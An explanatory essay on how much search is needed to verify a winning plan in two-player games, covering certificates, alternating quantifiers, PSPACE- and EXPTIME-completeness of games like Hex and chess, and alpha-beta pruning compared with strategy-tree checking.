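# Checking a plan against an opponent: when verification needs as much search as planning

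## What does it mean to check a plan when an opponent will reply?

Checking, or verifying, a plan means deciding whether it will achieve what its author claims. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, has long dealt with a simple version of this task, in which a checker inspects a finished answer. For many problems, inspecting an answer takes far less work than finding one. Checking a plan that an opponent will try to defeat, such as a winning attack in chess, is different because the plan's success depends on replies that nobody has made yet.

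### Answers that a checker can inspect

Sudoku is the usual example of a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check. The solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that each row, column and 3 × 3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9, which can take a lot of guessing and backtracking. Checking a finished grid takes 27 inspections (nine rows, nine columns, nine boxes) and a comparison with the digits printed at the start. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei uses Sudoku to introduce the "asymmetry of verification", his name for this difference in effort. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) adds the Eight Queens problem, which is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Checking an arrangement takes 28 comparisons, one for each pair of queens.

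Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs.

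The list of names is a certificate, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm a claim without redoing the search. The certificate is often the solution itself, but it can be something else. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the applied mathematician Cook gives the example of a large prime number. A checker can't tell that the number is prime by looking at it, and proving it from scratch takes a lot of computation, but whoever does that computation can also produce a certificate of primality that others can verify quickly.

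Cook also points out that it is harder to certify that a puzzle has no solution than that it has one. A solution can simply be shown, but if a search finds none, a doubter can ask whether it was thorough enough. Some problems allow a "certificate of infeasibility" that the doubter can check. Otherwise, no single attempt proves the claim, because it concerns every possible attempt.

Wei argues that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. But he does not think checking is always easier than doing the task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a person can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but testing it would take years. A program may be fairly simple to write, but showing that no attacker can break it may require a full security audit.

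### What the opponent changes

Chess problems show how an opponent changes the checking of a plan, because composers write them both with and without one. In a helpmate, Black and White cooperate to get Black's king checkmated. The solution to a helpmate in eight is one sequence of sixteen moves, and the checker plays it through to confirm that each move is legal and that the last one gives mate. As with a Sudoku, the checker only has to examine the proposed solution.

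In an ordinary "mate in two" the two sides no longer cooperate. White moves, Black replies in any legal way, and White's next move must be checkmate. A sequence of three moves that ends in mate doesn't by itself prove that White can force mate, since Black could have replied differently.

Thomas Taverner composed a well-known example in the 1880s. The correct first move, which problemists call the key, is a rook move into the corner that threatens nothing. If Black could pass, White would have no mate. But Black must move, and each of Black's nineteen legal replies weakens its defence enough to allow mate. One bishop capture leaves a square unguarded, and White's knight gives mate there. One rook move blocks a square the black king needed to escape, and White's queen gives mate. The full solution lists White's answer to each of the nineteen replies. Someone who saw only the rook move could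 not recognise it as the winning one without working through those replies.

Logicians express the difference with two phrases, "there is" and "for every", which they call quantifiers. The claim that a Sudoku is solvable needs only one: there is a way of filling the grid that obeys the rules. The claim that White can mate in two needs three, and they alternate:

*There is* a White move such that *for every* Black reply *there is* a White move that gives checkmate.

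Brumleve, Hamkins and Schlicht (2012), in *The mate-in-n problem of infinite chess is decidable*, recursively define what it means for White to win in at most *n* moves. White has already won if it is Black's turn and Black is in checkmate. If it is White's turn, White can win in at most *n* + 1 moves when some move leads to a position that White can win in at most *n*. If it is Black's turn, White can win in at most *n* + 1 moves when Black has at least one legal move and, whatever Black plays, White has a reply that leads to a position winnable in at most *n*. (Requiring that Black can move rules out stalemate, which is a draw.) Written out in full, the claim that White can mate in *n* has as many as 2*n* alternating quantifiers.

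Such a claim can sometimes be settled without searching through the moves. Brumleve and his co-authors study chess on a board without edges, where a queen may have infinitely many moves, so a search cannot finish even the first turn. They prove that a computer can still decide every mate-in-*n* question on that board, essentially because the rules for moving pieces there need no arithmetic beyond addition. The alternating quantifiers define what has to be true, but they don't determine whether search is the most efficient way to check it.

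### A move, a strategy tree or a policy

Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, survey games in which two players alternate, chance plays no part and neither side hides anything. A game tree can represent any such game. The starting position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each finished game is a leaf. The tree's size depends on the branching factor *b*, which is the number of moves available per turn, and the depth *d*, which is the number of turns the two sides take in total. A tree with the same branching factor throughout has *b*^*d* lines of play.

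Within that tree, "the plan" may mean several different objects, and the amount of work needed to check it depends heavily on which one the planner provides.

A planner may claim that a single move wins, such as Taverner's rook move, without sharing the rest of the plan.

The planner may instead hand over a strategy, a rule that gives one side's answer to every move the opponent can make. A strategy tree writes this rule out in full, with one answer for the strategy's owner and a branch for every possible reply. The printed solution to Taverner's problem is a strategy tree with nineteen branches.

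A strategy can also be a compact program, called a policy, that computes the next move from the position. A policy can be far shorter than the strategy tree it represents. In Nim, for example, two players take turns removing one or more tokens from any one heap, and whoever makes the last move wins. With two equal heaps, the second player can win by always taking as many tokens from one heap as the opponent just took from the other. That policy fits in one sentence, but its strategy tree has 39,366 lines of play for two heaps of ten tokens and more than two billion for two heaps of twenty.

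Suppose a chess problem asks for mate in two, and White has 30 legal moves, Black has 20 replies to each, and White then has 30 moves again. A solver who starts with nothing may have to test 30 × 20 × 30 = 18,000 final positions. A checker who is given White's correct first move must still look for a mate after each of Black's replies, which takes up to 20 × 30 = 600 tests. If the planner also supplies White's answer to each reply, the checker needs only 20 tests.

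| What the checker receives | What remains to be shown | Final positions to test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | There is a first move such that for every reply there is a mate | Up to 18,000 |
| The key move | For every reply there is a mate | Up to 600 |
| The strategy tree | For every reply, the listed answer is mate | 20 |
| A policy | For every reply, the move that the program computes is mate | 20, after running the program 20 times |

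The larger figures are upper bounds, because a solver can drop a first move as soon as it finds one reply that leaves White without a mate, and a checker can stop at the first mate it finds against each reply. If the claim is true, the 20 can't be reduced, because the checker has to cover every legal reply. The checker also has to list the replies independently, since a strategy tree that omits one of them doesn't prove the claim.

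Each addition to the plan removes a "there is" from the claim. The solver has to find the first move and the later ones. A checker given the key move has to find only the later ones, and a checker given the strategy tree has none to find. No addition removes the "for every", so the checker still has to go through Black's 20 replies in every row of the table.

A refutation is evidence that a plan fails, and what it must contain depends on the form of the plan. One line of play that ends badly is enough to refute a strategy tree or a policy, because the planner has already committed to an answer at every turn. It is not enough to refute a bare move, because the planner can always say that White should have continued differently. In the mate in two, a critic has to name a Black reply and then show that none of White's 30 next moves gives mate. In a longer game, the critic needs a whole counter-strategy.

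### How the cost grows

A computer can easily handle all of these numbers, but they grow quickly. For a mate in three with the same numbers of moves per turn, the solver's ceiling rises from 18,000 positions to 10.8 million, the ceiling for checking a key move rises from 600 to 360,000, and the count for the strategy tree rises from 20 to 400.

Complexity theory studies this kind of growth. It describes how the amount of computation needed increases with the size of the problem, *n*, such as the length of a formula or the width of a board. The main distinction is between polynomial growth, such as *n*³, and exponential growth, such as 2^*n*. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million and 2^*n* is a number with 31 digits.

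Theorists sort problems into classes by how the work they require grows with input size. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a checker can confirm in polynomial time, such as "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" for grids of any size. coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such certificates. "Is this Sudoku impossible?" is in coNP because a completed grid proves that the answer is no, while a "yes" has no obvious short proof.

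PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Games of limited length fall into this class because a program can explore the game tree while keeping only one line of play in memory at a time. EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

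Demaine and Hearn report that one-player puzzles with a limited number of moves are often NP-complete, and that adding an opponent typically makes them PSPACE-complete, as with Othello. If play can also go on for a very long time, the result is often EXPTIME-complete, as with chess on boards of growing size. Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam, is PSPACE-complete even though it has only one player, because a solution may take too many moves to write out as a short certificate.

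*Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (2026) turns puzzles into games to isolate the effect of an opponent. One example is based on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks for a round trip through a network that visits each point once. In the game version, Alice and Bob take turns choosing parts of the route. The player who moves last wins if the combined choices form a valid round trip; otherwise the other player wins. With one turn, the game is the original puzzle, which is in NP. Each further turn adds a quantifier and moves the problem up one level in a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy. When the number of turns can grow with the size of the problem, the game becomes PSPACE-complete.

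Theorists have proved that every algorithm for an EXPTIME-complete game needs exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved this for NP-complete puzzles. When Fortnow wrote in December 2026, it was still unknown whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. He expects no proof in his lifetime. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P either.

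The common remark that NP-complete puzzles take exponential time depends on a conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about a standard logic problem called 3-SAT. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the company had checked the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program, but no independent specialist had yet validated it. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* attributes the same claim to Anthropic. If the proof stands, 3-SAT has an algorithm that is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. That would not settle P versus NP or change the proven bounds for EXPTIME-complete games.

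A problem's complexity class is also a poor guide to the difficulty of any one instance. Ordinary chess has a board of one fixed size, and we can't use a theorem about ever larger boards to determine how much work a particular position requires. Fortnow makes the same point about P and NP: a polynomial algorithm might be too slow ever to use, and hard problems might coexist with programs that work well on the cases people care about. To learn how much work checking takes in practice, one has to count positions as well as classify problems.

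Even in the mate in two, the count is 18,000, 600 or 20, depending on what the planner hands over. In games too long to work through by hand, how much of the search that finds a winning plan must a checker repeat when the plan is a single move, a full strategy tree, or a policy?

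## Why is checking a single move about as hard as finding a winning one?

If the planner provides only a move, checking it takes nearly as much work as finding it. This is true of any game in which two players take turns and neither hides information.

Suppose a program can decide whether any given legal move in any position wins by force. A player can then find a winning move, or learn that none exists, by running the program on each legal move in turn. With *b* legal moves, this takes at most *b* runs.

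Suppose instead that a program can find a winning move whenever one exists and report when none does. We can check a move by White by making it and then running the program for Black. In a game without draws, White's move wins exactly when Black then has no winning move. In chess, which allows draws, the program has to look for a Black move that wins or draws. One run is enough, because finding a winning move for Black is the same kind of problem as finding one for White, one turn shorter.

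The amounts of work in the two tasks therefore differ by a factor of at most about *b*. In the mate in two, the solver had to examine at most 18,000 final positions and the checker at most 600. The ratio, 30, is the number of White's legal moves. A factor of this size doesn't affect whether a task takes polynomial time, as long as *b* grows polynomially. An *n* × *n* chessboard holds at most *n*² pieces, and on large boards no piece has more than 4*n* moves, so *b* is at most 4*n*³. A polynomial-time method for checking moves would therefore give one for finding them, and vice versa.

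The argument fails in games where a single turn offers exponentially many options. In Phutball, a game by the mathematician John Conway, a turn can be a long series of jumps by the ball, and the number of possible series can grow exponentially with the size of the board. *Phutball Endgames are Hard* (Demaine, Demaine and Eppstein, 2002) proves that deciding whether a player has an immediately winning move is NP-complete. Checking one proposed series is easy, since it only has to be played through. Checkers also allows several jumps in a turn, but a polynomial-time method can find an immediately winning move in that game.

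Checking a single move can be as hard as finding a winning one even without an opponent. Suppose a "move" in Sudoku means writing one digit in one cell. To check that a 7 can go in the top left corner, you have to find out whether the rest of the grid can still be completed, which is another Sudoku. A Sudoku solution is easy to check only because the solver can provide all the remaining digits along with the first. A chess player can't do the same with a list of moves, because the right continuation depends on the opponent's replies.

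### A formula played as a game

Complexity theorists study this problem using a game without a board. A Boolean formula joins variables, each of which is either true (1) or false (0), with the words "and", "or" and "not". A quantified Boolean formula also has a "there is" or a "for every" for each variable, as in this example:

*There is* an *x* such that *for every* *y* *there is* a *z* such that (*x* or *y*) and (not *y* or *z*) and (not *x* or *y* or not *z*).

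The quantified formula becomes a game if White chooses the values of the "there is" variables and Black chooses the values of the "for every" variables, in the order they appear. White wins if the formula is true once every value is chosen, which requires all three brackets to be true. The quantified formula is true exactly when White can force a win.

| White's *x* | Black's *y* | White's winning *z* |
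|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | None |

If White starts with *x* = 0, Black answers *y* = 0, which makes the first bracket false whatever *z* is. If White starts with *x* = 1, the first bracket is true whatever happens next. The other two brackets reduce to (not *y* or *z*) and (*y* or not *z*), which are both true only when *z* equals *y*. White therefore wins by choosing *x* = 1 and then copying Black's move.

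No fixed list of moves guarantees White a win, because Black chooses *y*. If White plays "*x* = 1, *z* = 1", Black wins with *y* = 0, and if White plays "*x* = 1, *z* = 0", Black wins with *y* = 1. White therefore needs a strategy that chooses *z* in response to *y*. If White could choose all three values, the list "1, 1, 1" would be a complete certificate, and a checker would only have to read three brackets.

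"Copy *y*" is a policy, much like the one for two equal heaps in Nim. (Checking a policy is a different task from checking a move, and a later section deals with it.)

The formula also shows why checking a first move is about as hard as finding one. To check *x* = 1, we substitute it into the formula and determine whether, for every *y*, there is a *z* such that (not *y* or *z*) and (*y* or not *z*). This is another quantified formula, with one variable fewer. If the original formula has 100 variables, checking the first move means evaluating a formula with 99. Since each variable has only two values, two such checks are enough to find White's first move.

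### Counting the alternations

The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by how many times their quantifiers alternate. Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, traces it to 1972, when Albert Meyer and his student Larry Stockmeyer studied how hard it is to tell whether a Boolean formula is as short as possible. A formula is not as short as possible if there is a shorter formula that agrees with it on every assignment of values to the variables. That claim has two quantifiers, and it doesn't seem to fit in either NP or coNP.

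A problem belongs to level *k* of the hierarchy if its "yes" answers have the following form, with *k* quantifiers that alternate:

*There is* a *y*₁ such that *for every* *y*₂ *there is* a *y*₃ ... such that *R*(input, *y*₁, ..., *y*ₖ) holds.

Here *R* is a test that runs in polynomial time, and each *y* is a string whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the input. Level 1 is NP, with *y*₁ as the certificate. Each level also has a partner class whose claims begin with "for every", and the partner of NP is coNP. Meyer and Stockmeyer proved that if P equals NP, every level of the hierarchy equals P.

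Supplying *y*₁ removes the opening "there is" and moves the problem down a level. Sudoku has only that one quantifier, so checking a solution takes polynomial time. At higher levels some quantifiers remain, although the checker's problem may still be easier than the planner's. This is consistent with the argument about *b* checks, because *y*₁ is a string with exponentially many possible values, too many to try. Each level is like a Phutball game with a fixed number of turns.

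In most board games, each move has a short description and the number of turns grows with the board. The claim that a player can win such a game can alternate polynomially many times between "there is a move" and "for every reply". Fixing the first move removes only one of these alternations, which still leaves polynomially many. Stockmeyer and Meyer showed that evaluating quantified Boolean formulas with no fixed limit on the alternations is PSPACE-complete. Checking a first move and finding one are therefore problems in the same complexity class.

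### Turning a computation into a game

In 1981, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved a more general connection between games and computation in *Alternation*. They defined an alternating machine, an imaginary computer that can branch into several continuations at each step. The machine accepts at a "there is" step if at least one continuation leads to acceptance, and at a "for every" step only if all of them do. We can think of White as choosing at the "there is" steps and Black at the "for every" steps.

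By the alternation theorem, an alternating machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory (PSPACE). With polynomial memory, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in exponential time (EXPTIME).

One half of the PSPACE result is straightforward, since an ordinary computer can explore an alternating machine's choices one sequence at a time, as it would search a game tree. The other half is more surprising: any computation that uses polynomial memory can be turned into a short game, even if the original problem had no opponent.

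Suppose a computer runs for 1,048,576 steps (2^20) and White claims that it finishes with the answer "yes". White first states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. Black picks the half of the run that he doubts, White states what the memory contained in the middle of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which is easy to check. If the original claim is true, White can defend it by telling the truth every time. If it is false, White's claim about at least one of the two halves must be false in each round, and Black can keep picking a false one until White is left defending a step the computer could not take.

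A halting run that uses polynomial memory can last exponentially many steps, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the whole argument takes polynomial time.

The EXPTIME result concerns games in which each position is small but play can go on for exponentially many turns. An ordinary computer can solve such a game by listing every position and working backwards. It marks the positions in which White has already won. It then repeatedly applies the rule that defined mate in *n* to mark positions one move further from the win, stopping when a pass adds no new marks. There are at most exponentially many positions, so this takes exponential time.

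Chandra and colleagues turn an exponentially long computation into a game in which the players argue about one symbol at a time. White claims that a certain cell of the computer's memory contains a certain symbol after step *t*. White then names the four neighbouring symbols from step *t* − 1 that determine it, and Black picks one to challenge. They work back in this way until they reach the input, where White's claim can be checked directly. The game may last exponentially many turns, but the players only have to keep track of the current symbols, the step number and the location of the cell. The step number and location can be exponentially large, but they take only polynomially many digits to write down.

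### Hex, Othello, chess, checkers and Go

Theorists apply this theory to board games by considering boards of every size and allowing play to start from any arrangement of pieces. Most of the results Demaine and Hearn survey follow the pattern of the alternation theorem, with the length of the game separating the PSPACE-complete games from the EXPTIME-complete ones.

In Hex, players take turns filling hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that Hex is PSPACE-complete, and Iwata and Kasai proved the same for Othello (Reversi) in 1994. Each move in these games permanently fills a cell, so a game can't have more moves than the board has cells.

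Chess pieces can move back and forth, so a game can last much longer. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. Their version has one king on each side and more pawns, bishops, rooks and queens as the board grows. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules in 1983 and for checkers in 1984. According to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018), these proofs are substantially more complex than those for puzzles or for games of limited length. Stockmeyer and Chandra had already proved EXPTIME-completeness in a 1979 paper for games invented for the purpose, including Peek, in which players slide perforated plates in and out of a box until a hole in every plate lines up.

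Small changes to the rules can change the classification. Checkers is EXPTIME-complete only if play can continue indefinitely without a capture. With a polynomial limit on the number of moves between captures, it becomes PSPACE-complete. The result for Go depends on the Japanese version of the ko rule, which prevents players from endlessly recapturing the same stone. Some other countries use a "superko" rule, which forbids repeating any earlier position. For that version, Demaine and Hearn report only that Go is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE and can be solved with exponential memory. A Utrecht thesis, *The computational complexity of Stratego perfect strategy*, argues that the proof for American checkers doesn't carry over to other variants, and attempts to adapt it for international checkers.

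The proofs translate a problem already known to be hard into positions on the board. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) showed that Go is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE by starting from quantified Boolean formulas. They converted a formula into a game called generalised geography, in which players take turns moving a token along arrows between points and may not return to a point. They then redrew the network of points and arrows so that no arrows crossed, and built it out of Go stones.

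In the usual construction of the geography game, each variable is a fork in the path, and the player who controls the variable sets its value by choosing a branch. Once all the variables have values, Black picks a bracket of the formula that he says is false, and White picks a term in it that she says is true. Black's only possible move then leads back to the fork for that term's variable. If White is right, the token has already visited that point and Black has no legal move. If she is wrong, Black can move there, and White gets stuck on the next turn. White can force a win in the geography game exactly when she can force one in the formula game, so a fast method for solving one would also solve the other.

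### What the theorems rule out

The EXPTIME results rule out fast checking of single moves, and they don't rely on any unproved assumption. Hartmanis and Stearns had shown that some problems can't be solved within a given time limit. They constructed one by simulating every program that meets the limit and giving the opposite answer. It follows that EXPTIME contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Since every problem in EXPTIME translates efficiently into generalised chess positions, generalised chess has no polynomial-time algorithm either.

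Suppose a polynomial-time method could check whether a move wins in generalised chess. Running it on every legal move, at most 4*n*³ times, would show whether the position is won. That would be a polynomial-time algorithm for generalised chess, which can't exist, so the checking method can't exist either. The same reasoning applies to checkers and to Go under Japanese rules. It doesn't rule out a fast method that works only on some positions or sometimes makes mistakes.

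For Hex and Othello, the conclusion depends on the unproven conjecture that P does not equal PSPACE. If they are equal, both games have polynomial-time algorithms, and checking a move is easy. Hardly anyone expects this, since it would also make P equal to NP.

These results are about checking a move on its own, but a planner might try to help the checker by adding a certificate. Suppose every won position in Hex had a certificate of polynomial length that a checker could confirm in polynomial time. Hex would then be in NP. Every problem in PSPACE translates efficiently into Hex, so we could certify a "yes" answer to any of them by translating the problem into a Hex position and supplying that position's certificate. PSPACE would then be contained in NP, and since NP is contained in PSPACE, the two classes would be equal.

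That would also give every impossible Sudoku, of any size, a short proof that it is impossible, because "Is this Sudoku impossible?" is a question in PSPACE. NP would equal coNP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its first level. Most complexity theorists don't believe this, but again no one has disproved it.

The argument covers any certificate that a checker reads without asking questions, whether it is a written strategy, a program or a mathematical proof. It shows that, unless NP equals PSPACE, some won positions in Hex have no short certificate, but it does not show that any particular position lacks one. Two equal heaps in Nim have a one-sentence winning policy and a short proof that it works, and many Hex positions may also be easy to certify.

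In generalised chess, too, nobody has ruled out that every won position has a short certificate, which would make NP equal EXPTIME. We know that no fast method can check every bare move, but it is still a conjecture that certificates can't always help.

### The objection that a chessboard has 64 squares

Chess is played on a board of fixed size, so it has finitely many positions. A table could in principle list the result of each one, and a computer with that table could check any move by looking up the position after it. Demaine and Hearn point out that 8 × 8 checkers can, in theory, be played perfectly in constant time for this reason. Theorems about ever larger boards don't settle how hard it is to check a move on a board of fixed size.

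These hardness results don't necessarily apply to the opening position either, even on larger boards. The proofs use contrived arrangements of pieces that might never come up in a real game. Lichtenstein and Sipser acknowledge that their result doesn't automatically apply to a game of Go that starts on an empty board. In Hex, John Nash proved with a short argument that the first player can win from the empty board, although deciding the winner from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete.

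The enormous number of possible moves in chess doesn't prove that the game is hard. In a later note, Fraenkel observes that moderately sized games of Nim have more moves than chess and a very easy winning strategy, and he asks whether chess might also have an easy strategy that nobody has found. Such a strategy would have to exploit something particular to the 8 × 8 board or to the positions that arise in normal play, because his theorem with Lichtenstein rules out a quick general method that also works from every position on larger boards.

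Theorists can sometimes prove that a problem is hard at one specific size. In his doctoral thesis, Stockmeyer studied the problem of deciding which sentences are true in a certain logical theory of the whole numbers. Fortnow reports that any circuit that solves it for sentences of up to 616 symbols would need more than 10^123 gates. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would not fit in a universe with a radius of 11 billion light years, the size Stockmeyer assumed. For a more recent estimate of 78 billion light years, Fortnow calculates that the sentences would need 619 symbols. Nobody has proved anything comparable for chess on the standard 64-square board.

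The argument at the start of this section, however, works on a board of any size. In an ordinary chess position with 30 legal moves, any method for checking a move can be used to find a winning one in at most 30 runs, whether the method is fast or slow.

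## How much smaller is the search for checking than the search for finding?

If a game lasts *d* turns and each turn offers *b* moves, the full game tree has *b*^*d* lines. Giving the checker a winning first move reduces the search by a factor of at most about *b*. A full strategy reduces it far more, because the owner's moves are already fixed and only the opponent's turns add branches. If both sides take the same number of turns, the strategy tree has *b*^(*d*/2) lines, the square root of the number in the full tree.

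A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. With *b* = 35 and eight turns, four by each side, the full tree has about 2.25 trillion final positions and a strategy tree has 1,500,625. The checker's work still grows exponentially, since each further pair of turns multiplies it by 35, compared with 1,225 for the full tree.

This comparison makes finding look harder than it is. A searcher can often skip the rest of a branch because what she has already seen makes it irrelevant.

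### Skipping positions with alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning is the standard method for skipping such branches. According to *Alpha Beta*, a page on ChessProgramming.org, several researchers invented it independently from the 1950s onwards, and John McCarthy proposed it at the Dartmouth Workshop in 1956.

In a small example, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and every final position has a score. White wants a high score and Black wants a low one, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest score that Black's replies to it can produce.

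| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The searcher starts with A, reads all three scores and learns that A is worth 5. The first reply to B gives 3, so Black can hold White to 3 or less there. B can't beat A, and she can skip the other two scores in that row. The first score after C is 4, which rules out C in the same way. She has found White's best move after reading five of the nine scores.

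How much she saves depends on the order in which she reads the rows. If she starts with B, she learns that White is sure of at least 3. No score in C's row is that low, so she has to read the whole row to learn that C is worth 4. No score in A's row is as low as 4, so she has to read that whole row too, and she ends up reading all nine scores.

In a longer game, the searcher keeps two bounds, which give alpha-beta pruning its name. Alpha is the score White has already secured elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the score Black can already hold her to. The searcher abandons a position once its score is certain to fall outside these bounds. A bound found near the root can cut off branches many turns deeper. Baudet (1977), in *On the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, works through a four-turn tree with two moves per turn, in which the searcher reads 8 of the 16 final scores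 and still finds the correct value.

### The smallest possible search

In the example with nine scores, a search in any order would have had to examine at least five of the scores to establish White's best result. To prove that the position is worth exactly 5, the searcher has to show that White can get at least 5 and that Black can stop her from getting more.

White's half of the proof is a strategy tree in which White plays A and the three possible replies lead to scores of 5, 7 and 6. Black's half is another strategy tree, with one reply to each of A, B and C, leading to scores of 5, 3 and 4. The two trees share only the line of play that results when both sides follow their strategies, so the whole proof contains 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 scores.

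Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, gave the minimum for any tree with the same number of moves at every turn:

*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1

The brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. The formula goes back to a theorem by Michael Levin, which appeared in a 1961 memo. For Baudet's tree, the minimum is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 scores, so alpha-beta read one more than necessary. For 35 moves per turn and eight turns, the minimum is 3,001,249.

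A searcher who always tries the best move first therefore examines about twice as many final positions as someone who checks one side's strategy, 3,001,249 against 1,500,625. The extra positions belong to the opponent's half of the proof. If the game can only be won or lost, and White wins, the searcher can skip that half and examine exactly as many final positions as the checker.

(With an odd number of turns, one side moves once more than the other, and the two strategy trees differ in size by a factor of *b*.)

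For a claim that White wins within eight turns, the amount of work depends on the form of the plan and on how well the person doing the work can guess:

| What the checker receives | Final positions if she skips nothing | Final positions if she guesses every move correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 2.25 trillion | 1,500,625 |
| The first move | About 64 billion | 1,500,625 |
| The strategy tree | 1,500,625 | 1,500,625 |
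| A policy, played out against every reply | 1,500,625 | 1,500,625 |

Checking a strategy takes less search than finding one only because the searcher also explores wrong guesses. A searcher who always tried the right move first would gain nothing from being told the first move, or even the whole strategy.

In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) measured how well three tournament programs guessed which move to try first: Chinook for checkers, Keyano for Othello and Phoenix for chess. They looked at positions where one good move was enough to end the search of that branch. Where the programs were searching many turns ahead, the first move they tried was good enough more than 90–95% of the time. Close to the end of the search, where most of the positions are, the figure was roughly 90%, except for Keyano, where it was 75%.

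This success came partly from earlier, shallower searches. The programs stored the best move they found in each position and tried it first in the next, deeper search. Plaat and colleagues also list earlier results for four chess programs, which searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum. These programs looked only a limited number of turns ahead, but within that limit they did not do much more work than a checker would have.

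### Searching without good guesses

Theorists have also studied searchers who have no idea which move to try first. They usually model this as a game with two moves per turn and only two results, win or loss. They call its game tree an AND-OR tree because White needs one winning move at each of her turns (an OR), while at Black's turns both moves must lead to a win for White (an AND).

Suppose a game has *n* final positions and gives each side the same number of turns. If White wins, her strategy tree is a certificate with √*n* final positions. A game of 20 turns, with two possible moves at each turn, has 1,048,576 final positions, and the certificate has 1,024 of them.

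A searcher who follows a fixed rule may have to read all *n* final positions. Lovász and Young, in *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties*, prove this with an adversary who decides each result only when the searcher asks for it. The adversary makes a final position a loss for White if White chooses between it and an alternative, and a win for White if Black chooses. In both cases the alternative still matters, so each answer removes only one position from the tree, and the outcome remains open until the searcher has read the last one.

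Randomness helps the searcher, because no adversary can then prepare a tree that defeats her rule. At each turn she picks one of the two moves at random and works out whether it wins for the player who made it. She examines the other move only if the first doesn't win.

The expected cost follows from two equations. Let *W*(*k*) be the greatest expected number of final positions she reads when the player to move can win and *k* turns remain, and let *L*(*k*) be the corresponding number when that player loses:

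*L*(*k*) = 2*W*(*k* − 1)

*W*(*k*) = *L*(*k* − 1) + ½*W*(*k* − 1)

In a lost position both moves fail, so the searcher has to examine both. Each leads to a position that the other player wins, so the search takes 2*W*(*k* − 1). In a won position, the worst case is that only one of the two moves wins. The searcher has to examine that move, which takes *L*(*k* − 1), and half the time she examines the losing move first, which adds *W*(*k* − 1).

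Starting from *W*(0) = *L*(0) = 1, both quantities grow by a factor of about 1.686 per turn in the long run, while the number of final positions, *n*, doubles. The search therefore reads about *n*^0.753 of them. *Probabilistic Boolean Decision Trees and the Complexity of Evaluating Game Trees* (Saks and Wigderson, 1986) showed that no randomised search can achieve a smaller exponent on such trees.

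For a game of 20 turns that White can win, the numbers are:

| Who reads the tree | Final positions read |
|---|---|
| A checker with White's strategy tree | 1,024 |
| A randomised searcher, on average, on the hardest tree | About 32,000 |
| A searcher with a fixed rule, on the hardest tree | 1,048,576 |

The randomised searcher does about 32 times the work of the checker, and this ratio grows with the length of the game. But the adversary's trees are an unusually harsh test for the fixed rule. Baudet analysed alpha-beta on trees whose final scores are random and independent, and measured its work by the number of moves per turn that would produce a full tree as large as the part it searched. Perfect guesses reduce this number from *b* to √*b*. With random scores it grows in proportion to *b*/ln *b*, which is a much smaller saving when *b* is large.

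### A needle in a haystack

For comparison, a search with no opponent and no clues might involve *n* closed drawers, one of which may contain a needle. A checker who is told which drawer to open needs to open only that one, while a searcher may have to open all *n*.

With a trillion drawers, finding can take a trillion times as much work as checking. In a game tree with a trillion final positions and the same number of turns for each side, a searcher that follows a fixed rule may also have to read all trillion, but the checker has to read only a million. The opponent narrows the gap by making checking harder, while the worst case for finding stays the same.

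Finding can take much more search than checking only if one of the two possible answers takes many results to prove. Let *C*₁ be the number of results that is always enough to prove a win when there is one, and *C*₀ the same for a loss. Lovász and Young show that some deterministic search always settles the question after reading at most *C*₀ × *C*₁ results. This holds for any yes-or-no question that depends on a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, whether or not it comes from a game.

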